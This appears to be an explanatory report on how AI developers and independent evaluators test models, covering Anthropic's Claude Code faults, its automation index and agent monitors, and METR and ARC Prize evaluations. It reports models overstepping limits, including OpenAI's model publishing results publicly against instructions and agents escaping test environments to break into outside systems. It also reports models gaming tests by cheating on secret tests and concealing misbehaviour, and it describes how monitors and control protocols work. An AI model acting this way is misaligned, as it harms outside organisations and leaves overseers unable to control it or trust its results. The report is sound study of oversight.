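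Averages also understated how badly the fault affected some people. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later requests in the same conversation were likely to go there too. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Anthropic adds that the faults were harder to detect in its tests because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

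The 2025 postmortem mentions spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups, but it doesn't discuss dogfooding. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive tests, run them continuously on the live service, and build better tools for investigating customers' reports.

Internal use by staff, or dogfooding, has a larger part in the 2026 account. Claude Code normally keeps a record of its reasoning so that it can later see why it made a change. To save time and computing, Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning just once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept deleting it at every later step, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, as well as tests and dogfooding.

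InfoQ (2026) attributes this partly to staff using different builds (versions of the program) from customers. Anthropic says that both an experiment that ran only inside the company and an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning made the bug harder to reproduce. The display change hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the customers' version, so having more staff use that version might have helped only a little.

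The limit on answer length passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic later removed lines from Claude's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a drop of 3 per cent. A single user could hardly notice a change that small. If an engineer gives the system 50 tasks a week and its success rate falls from 80 to 77 per cent, she can expect 1.5 more failures a week, but chance alone typically moves the number by nearly three. If 100 engineers recorded their results for a week, their 5,000 tasks would include about 150 extra failures, compared with chance variation of about 28. Staff use can therefore reveal small declines if someone counts the failures across many users, but individual impressions probably won't.

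Anthropic misjudged what customers wanted when it lowered Claude's default reasoning setting. It had found in testing that the lower setting made Claude slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. The company thought this was a good trade, but many customers disagreed. Staff who understand the settings can choose another one for a hard problem, but most customers kept the default even after Anthropic made the choice more visible.

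Customers eventually supplied much of the evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that executives at first attributed the complaints to changes the company had already announced. Stella Laurenzo, an outside user, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but the symptoms match closely.

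In April 2026 Anthropic promised that a larger share of its staff would use exactly the version that customers use, instead of the one for testing new features. It didn't say how large a share or by when. One drawback is that staff using the public version can't find faults in the next one. A company needs some staff on each version, and it needs to know which version a report is about.

Anthropic also tested whether AI review would have caught the deletion bug. Opus 4.7 found it when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging, but the engineers already knew which changes contained the bug. In ordinary use, a reviewer would also have to read the model's false alarms about correct changes, and Anthropic does not report how many there would be.

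### When internal use is itself risky

A chatbot's bad answer does little damage if an employee recognises it, but an AI agent can act before anyone checks what it is doing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) described limited internal use of a model that can work on one task for a very long time. The model sometimes went beyond the limits OpenAI had set, in ways the tests before internal release had not revealed, and OpenAI suspended access to it.

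In one case, the model published results on a public website although its instructions allowed only an internal channel. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but outsiders had already seen the results and used them. Earlier models had given up when they met the same obstacle, while this one kept trying for an hour before it found a way round. A half-hour test would have missed the problem. (This happened during an internal evaluation, so what OpenAI calls internal use includes more than staff doing their ordinary work.)

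The incident did little apparent harm, but it shows that a company's internal use of its own systems can put outsiders at risk without their consent. OpenAI says it found the problems before more people could use the model because it had limited and monitored access. It could have isolated the model more, but it might then have missed a problem that depends on real tools and permissions.

OpenAI used the incidents to build new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because individually acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. The monitor can pause a session and ask the user to review it. The user can let the work continue if it was a false alarm, so the safeguard still depends on one person's judgment. Frequent false alarms could make that person careless, and OpenAI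 says it has been tuning the system to interrupt less often.

OpenAI tested the safeguards by rerunning a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI gives no numbers, and the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in the reruns. OpenAI had also designed the safeguards in response to these incidents, so the results are weaker evidence of how well the safeguards would handle new ones. By 20 July, limited access had been back for several weeks, and OpenAI had observed no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

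### Anthropic's measure of its own automation

Developers also use their experience with their own systems to measure how much work those systems do. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. On 17 September, the company published a prototype of such a measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

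The index uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 collaborates by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other records of its work, and its own models assigned the ratings.

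Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, according to the index, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work, including the 26 per cent Claude led, was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5.

The rise is more informative than the level, because a judge that consistently over-credited Claude would have reported a high share in February too. The judge's false positive rate is the share of tasks not led by Claude that it wrongly counts as led by Claude. If the judge is at least as likely to count a task that Claude did lead, the reported share can't be lower than this rate, so the rate was below 1 per cent in February. If it was still that low in August, false positives explain at most about one point of the 26, and Claude led at least 25 per cent of the recorded work.

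But f may have risen even if the rating model stayed the same. By August, far more tasks probably involved close collaboration between Claude and a person, and these are the easiest to mistake for tasks that Claude led. Staff may also have changed how they write about their work. To check whether f rose, Anthropic could have people rate a random sample of tasks from both months without telling them the date or the model's rating. More than one person should rate each task, because human raters can also be lenient or severe.

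Even an accurate index might rise without Claude taking over any human work. Suppose staff complete 74 tasks themselves and ask Claude to do 26 small jobs that nobody would have bothered with before. Claude now leads 26 per cent of all tasks, but the staff still do the same amount of work. How much the index rises depends on how it weights large and small tasks.

The index doesn't measure speed, either. If 26 per cent of the original work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Time spent supervising the AI would reduce that gain, while AI help with the other tasks would increase it. An AI system can also lead a task and get it wrong, and a high share of AI-led work doesn't show that people have checked the results.

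Because the records are private, readers outside the company can't rate them again. Anthropic said in September that it planned to let outside evaluators verify such measures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed on 5 November. It assessed how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, and it reports that the company redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative.

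Anthropic also published figures on how it oversees its agents. In August, about 30,000 of them were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an automatic monitor examined more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A second monitor flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automatic review, which passes about 50 of the most serious, or one in 2,000, to people. That may be a sensible use of people's time if the automatic review ranks the records well, but readers can't tell from these totals how many serious cases are among the flagged records that people don't see. Anthropic could estimate that number by having people read a random sample of those records.

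## What independent evaluation adds, and how it compares with dogfooding

Independent evaluators could check private figures, such as Anthropic's automation index, for readers who can't. But some evaluators are much more independent than others, because an evaluator may need the developer's money, access to its models or its permission to publish.

### Five parts of independence

One can judge how independent an evaluator is by asking who pays it, who chooses the tests, what access it gets, who decides what it publishes, and whether it can delay a release.

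Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, generally asks its clients to pay market rates. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo refuses work if the payment depends on the result, and keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI agents, relies on donations and has taken no money from AI companies, although they give it a lot of free model use. One of METR's funders is UK AISI, the British government body that also tests AI models, so those two evaluators aren't entirely separate.

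ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs puzzle benchmarks for AI, accepts donations from AI companies and announced that five of them were sponsoring its latest benchmark. Under its testing policy, sponsors have no say over what it tests or when it publishes, and staff and board members with a personal interest in a company must stay out of decisions about that company's results. Three outside academics also review its methods, though not each result.

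The table compares these four with a legally required auditor. No such AI auditor has much of a track record yet, so the last row describes what a law could do, using financial auditing as the model.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Who chooses the tests | Access | Who decides what to publish | Power to delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid contractor (such as Apollo) | The developer | Both, by contract | Set by contract | Set by contract | None |
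| METR | Donors | METR, within the access it gets | Voluntary, varies by project | Varies by project | None |
| UK AISI | Taxpayers | UK AISI, within the access it gets | Voluntary, sometimes before release | UK AISI, within its agreements | None |
| ARC Prize | Donors, including AI companies | ARC Prize | Use of the model | ARC Prize, within 30 days of release | None |
| Legally required auditor | Usually the developer | The law or a regulator | The law can compel it | The law can require a public report | Only if the law grants it |

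An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its June 2026 evaluation of the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model. METR (2026) explains that both sides informally understood this review as a check for confidential information, and that METR did not change its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that rested on private information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

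METR had more freedom in a pilot study of how AI agents might escape control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could remove private information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting removals, partly to keep good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

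Any company could also withdraw without public notice before it approved the use of its private information. This could make the industry look safer than it is, because a company with bad results has the most reason to leave, and readers can't tell from a list of participants whether another company dropped out.

An evaluator can avoid all this by testing models that anyone can download or buy access to. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen in which neither company was involved. But an evaluator working this way sees only the model, not the training records, the safeguards around internal use or the staff who could explain a strange result.

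### One model with two scores

Even an evaluator that chooses its own tests has to decide how to run them. In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Players score higher if they use fewer moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another.

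The set-ups differed in their harness, the software that shows the model each position and passes on its moves. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compacts a long conversation so the model can continue without losing what it learned.

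| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness affected scores more than the level of reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness than with maximum effort in the standard one. Small differences within a column mean less, because ARC Prize's policy is to run each test only once. Chance might explain why high effort beat maximum effort in the right-hand column.

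ARC Prize regards the Standard harness as the fair way to compare companies, because every model gets the same simple interface. It also thinks a future AI with general, human-like abilities should be able to solve the games under those conditions. In its view, the other harness instead measures how well a model performs with the tools its developer built for it.

OpenAI had argued for the second approach in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew past 175,000 characters. When OpenAI switched on the two settings it uses in its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3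 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI recommends that evaluators use these settings because they match real use.

Both readings seem right for different purposes. A customer deciding whether to use Astra in ChatGPT should care more about the higher score, since ChatGPT also keeps the model's reasoning. For someone asking how far Astra is ahead of Sol, the comparable figures are 62.7 and 7.8 per cent. But even identical conditions may handicap a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning.

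It is a mistake to compare scores from the two set-ups directly. TNW reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent without mentioning that the harness had changed. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, leads with the 99.9 per cent. ARC Prize made the error easy to correct by running both set-ups on games it keeps private and labelling each score.

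ARC Prize sets its own rules, however, and can make exceptions to them. Its policy caps each run at $10,000, but every Astra run it listed cost more than $17,000 at retail prices. There is no evidence that this biased the scores, though a legally required auditor would probably have to explain the exception.

### An estimate between 11 and 270 hours

METR's evaluation of Sol raised a different problem, because the model often cheated. METR wanted to estimate Sol's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what was in the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

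The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The way cheating is scored can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails four and cheats on four. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 33 per cent if the cheated tasks are excluded, and 60 per cent if cheating counts as success. Only the last rate is above half, so only under that rule would the model's time horizon be longer than these tasks.

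METR doesn't consider any of its three figures robust. The lowest treats every detected cheat as if the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which may be wrong, and it depends on METR having detected the cheating. The figure that leaves out cheated attempts has no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The highest is far beyond the range METR trusts its tasks to measure reliably. METR adds that the wording of the tasks and prompts may affect how often a model cheats.

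Better estimates would need more long tasks, which also take up expert time. To know that a task takes a skilled person 270 hours, somebody has to do it or make a careful estimate. Doing it once would take nearly seven weeks of full-time work, and one person's time is a poor guide to how long others would need. Somebody also has to read the model's attempts to check for cheating, which takes longer as the attempts get longer.

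METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. But it based this partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. The conclusion may well be correct, but an evaluator that runs out of suitable tasks has to rely more on the developer's evidence.

### The case for letting outsiders in

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that AI developers are far behind the software industry in handling outsiders' reports of flaws. They propose three changes. First, researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct, so that developers could more easily reproduce the flaws and sort the reports. Second, developers would accept reports on a wide range of flaws, not only security holes, and would promise not to take legal action against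 researchers who follow the rules. Third, a shared system would pass reports on to everyone a flaw might affect.

The last proposal matters because many developers' systems share weaknesses. In Gray Swan's contest to break AI agents, for example, many attacks worked on several companies' models. A researcher who reports such an attack to only one company leaves the other companies' customers exposed.

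These changes would help outsiders report what they find, but someone still has to read the reports. The legal promise would probably lead to more reports, and curl's developers found that even accurate ones can overwhelm a small team. A standard form should reduce the time each report takes, so the total expert workload could rise or fall.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies, with the same access as employees, rather than test only the finished product. Its main example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security benchmark. The paper says no test of a final version could have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

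Apollo gives three general reasons. The worst failures may happen while a company is using a model internally, before any release. The danger depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and an evaluator can't judge these from the model alone. Some models can recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Apollo has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since companies pay it for evaluations. But METR, which takes no company money, makes much the same argument about internal use.

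### Developers' objections

Giving outsiders access creates security risks, because attackers can try to steal from the evaluator instead of the developer. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but an evaluator with a few dozen staff is unlikely to match the security of a large AI company. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping the evaluators' work on its own premises and computers, as OpenAI has chosen to do.

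Confidentiality is harder to settle. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that companies fear evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals, and that the information a company wants to protect may be what shows how risky its model is. To limit who knows what, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. For the most sensitive projects, only the researchers directly involved know which company's model they are testing. These limits protect against leaks but don't resolve whether the public needs to know the information.

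Developers may also object to the delay. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an assessment that will take six weeks. A company that waited that long before every release could fall behind a competitor that didn't. Evaluators who start during training could do much of the work before the model is ready, which is another reason for early access. But if they find something serious in the last week, the company still has to choose between delaying the release and accepting the risk.

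Evaluators also make mistakes, and these can do more harm than producing a wrong score. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Claude models got onto the open internet from security tests that should have had no connection to it, then broke into outside organisations' real systems. The models' behaviour was worrying, but the tests were also misconfigured and unsafe. Irregular, an outside contractor that specialises in such tests, was involved in them. When a developer and a contractor share the work, each may assume that the other has checked the network.

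That is a good reason to have someone check a test environment before running a capable model in it. It's a weaker reason to keep outsiders away, because developers' own tests go wrong too, as when OpenAI's agents escaped during OpenAI's own evaluation.

### Staff use and outside tests compared

Dogfooding and independent evaluation tend to be strong in different places.

| | Dogfooding | Independent evaluation |
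|---|---|---|
| Access | Unreleased versions, colleagues and internal records | Whatever the developer or the law allows |
| Realism | Real work, sometimes for days at a time | Mostly prepared tasks, unless evaluators can study internal use |
| Speed | Starts as soon as a version works | Often waits for a contract and access |
| Incentives | Staff want a good product but may also want a prompt release | Evaluators gain from finding faults but may need the developer's goodwill |
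| Expertise | Staff know the system and their own jobs | Evaluators know how to test, and may know fields the company doesn't |
| Publication | The company decides | Ranges from company approval to full control |

The clearest advantage of outsiders is that they can spend all their time trying to make something fail. A company's staff work alongside its monitoring systems every day, but few have a reason to try to evade them. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Earlier in 2026, a single METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in three weeks. Together, the two exercises took only about nine person-weeks.

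Staff are better placed than outside evaluators to find faults that appear only in long, ordinary use, such as the bug that made Claude Code forget its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's own staff missed that bug, but an outside evaluator with a few weeks and a list of prepared tasks would probably have missed it too.

Publication may matter most when a company already has a warning and must decide what to do. OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update although some of its testers felt uneasy about it. If an outside evaluator had been free to publish the same concern, OpenAI would at least have had to answer it in public.

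The two methods can also support each other. In its evaluation of Sol, METR used incidents that OpenAI had found by monitoring its own staff's use of the model. Some involved the model trying to conceal its misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and shared these incidents, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR would be more worried if a future model showed far fewer problems, since the model might have learned to hide them. Outsiders would need deep access to the company's systems to tell whether such a model was behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour better.

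### Estimating what both groups missed

When two groups search the same system separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many faults neither has found. Biologists use the same method to count animals they can't see. Suppose staff find 30 faults, outsiders find 20, and 12 faults are on both lists. Staff found 12 of the outsiders' 20, or 60 per cent. If they also found 60 per cent of all the faults, the total is

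30/0.6 = 30 × 20/12 = 50.

Together the groups found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 different faults, so an estimated 12 remain. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the estimated total has a standard error of about six.

The method assumes that a fault that one group finds is no more likely than any other to be found by the other group. This is usually false, because some faults are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone. Suppose the system really has 25 obvious faults and 100 subtle ones, and the groups find them at these rates:

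| | Obvious faults (25) | Subtle faults (100) | Expected total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 72% | 12% | 30 |
| Outsiders | 64% | 4% | 20 |
| Both | 46% | 0.5% | 12 |

The totals are the same as before, so the estimate is still 50, but the system has 125 faults and 87 of them remain. The overlap comes almost entirely from the obvious faults, and it makes both groups look more thorough than they are. If neither group tries, say, very long conversations in Hungarian, faults that appear only there can't affect the estimate.

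The estimate can also be too high. If staff look mainly at code and outsiders mainly at dangerous requests, few faults will appear on both lists, even if each group has searched its own area well. Someone also has to decide when two reports describe the same fault, and if they miss two of the 12 matches, the estimated total rises to 60 and the estimated number still unfound rises from 12 to 20.

The shared blind spots are probably the bigger problem when evaluators come from the same small field as the developers and use similar tests. If the estimate suggests that many faults remain, more searching is worthwhile, but a low estimate does not prove that the search is complete. A company could make the estimate more useful by calculating it separately for each kind of fault and choosing outsiders who work differently from its staff.

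### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly made a similar pledge. Both described access like an employee's. Within weeks, the two companies were negotiating over what such evaluators could publish. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reports that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, although Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings without such control. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

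Anthropic started with Accenture, a consulting firm that it pays directly. Tom's Guide notes that the two companies already run a joint business group, and that some evaluators have published an open letter against such commercial ties. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was also starting work with employee-like access and would publish its results. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods and conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators.

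OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could work covertly against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and test its monitoring. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help OpenAI's researchers find problems during training.

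According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the limits it worked under. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms in detail. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

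That last right is valuable, because readers learn from a refusal that evidence is missing. But assessors have much less access than employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with staff it hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

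Employees may also be afraid to answer evaluators' questions, in which case a formal right to interview them is of little use. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

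### What the accord and the laws require

On 29 September, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Signatories pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but the accord is voluntary. A company can choose its evaluator and negotiate the evaluator's access, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done.

State laws can compel developers to disclose how they manage serious risks, which gives outsiders something to check. The Decoder groups Illinois SB 315 with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as transparency bills that Anthropic supported. Amodei argued in June that transparency was no longer enough and called for compulsory tests by qualified third parties, covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that poses an unacceptable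 risk, whereas the voluntary evaluators have no power to delay a release.

In its 2025 form, California's AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency before they carry out certain AI audits, and would let people report an auditor's misconduct. A public register would make it easier to spot an auditor with a bad record or a conflict of interest. But it wouldn't show that an enrolled auditor can find a subtle fault, which is much harder for a state agency to test.

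### Whether there are enough evaluators

More requirements to use evaluators will achieve little without more people who can do the work. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so money is probably not its main constraint. Barnes, METR's founder, has said the central constraint is hiring excellent researchers and engineers, and that the salaries AI companies offer them make this harder. AI companies can afford to pay evaluators well, but then the evaluators depend on them financially.

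After Anthropic's October announcement, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expects a small team with an employee's access to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. According to Anthropic, one of its monitors flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week. If six evaluators each did nothing but review these records for 30 hours a week, at five minutes per record, they would get through 2,160, or about 2 per cent.

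That would be enough for a random sample, but a poor way to find the three or four records that show a serious attempt to escape control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes narrowing the work by having developers make specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or refute. This makes better use of a small team, but the evaluators may miss dangers that no claim covers.

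Some safeguards that companies want would make the shortage worse. According to Reuters, one proposal would stop evaluators from working at two companies at the same time. That would protect trade secrets, but METR, which has agreed to work with both Anthropic and OpenAI, would need two separate teams from the same small pool of specialists.
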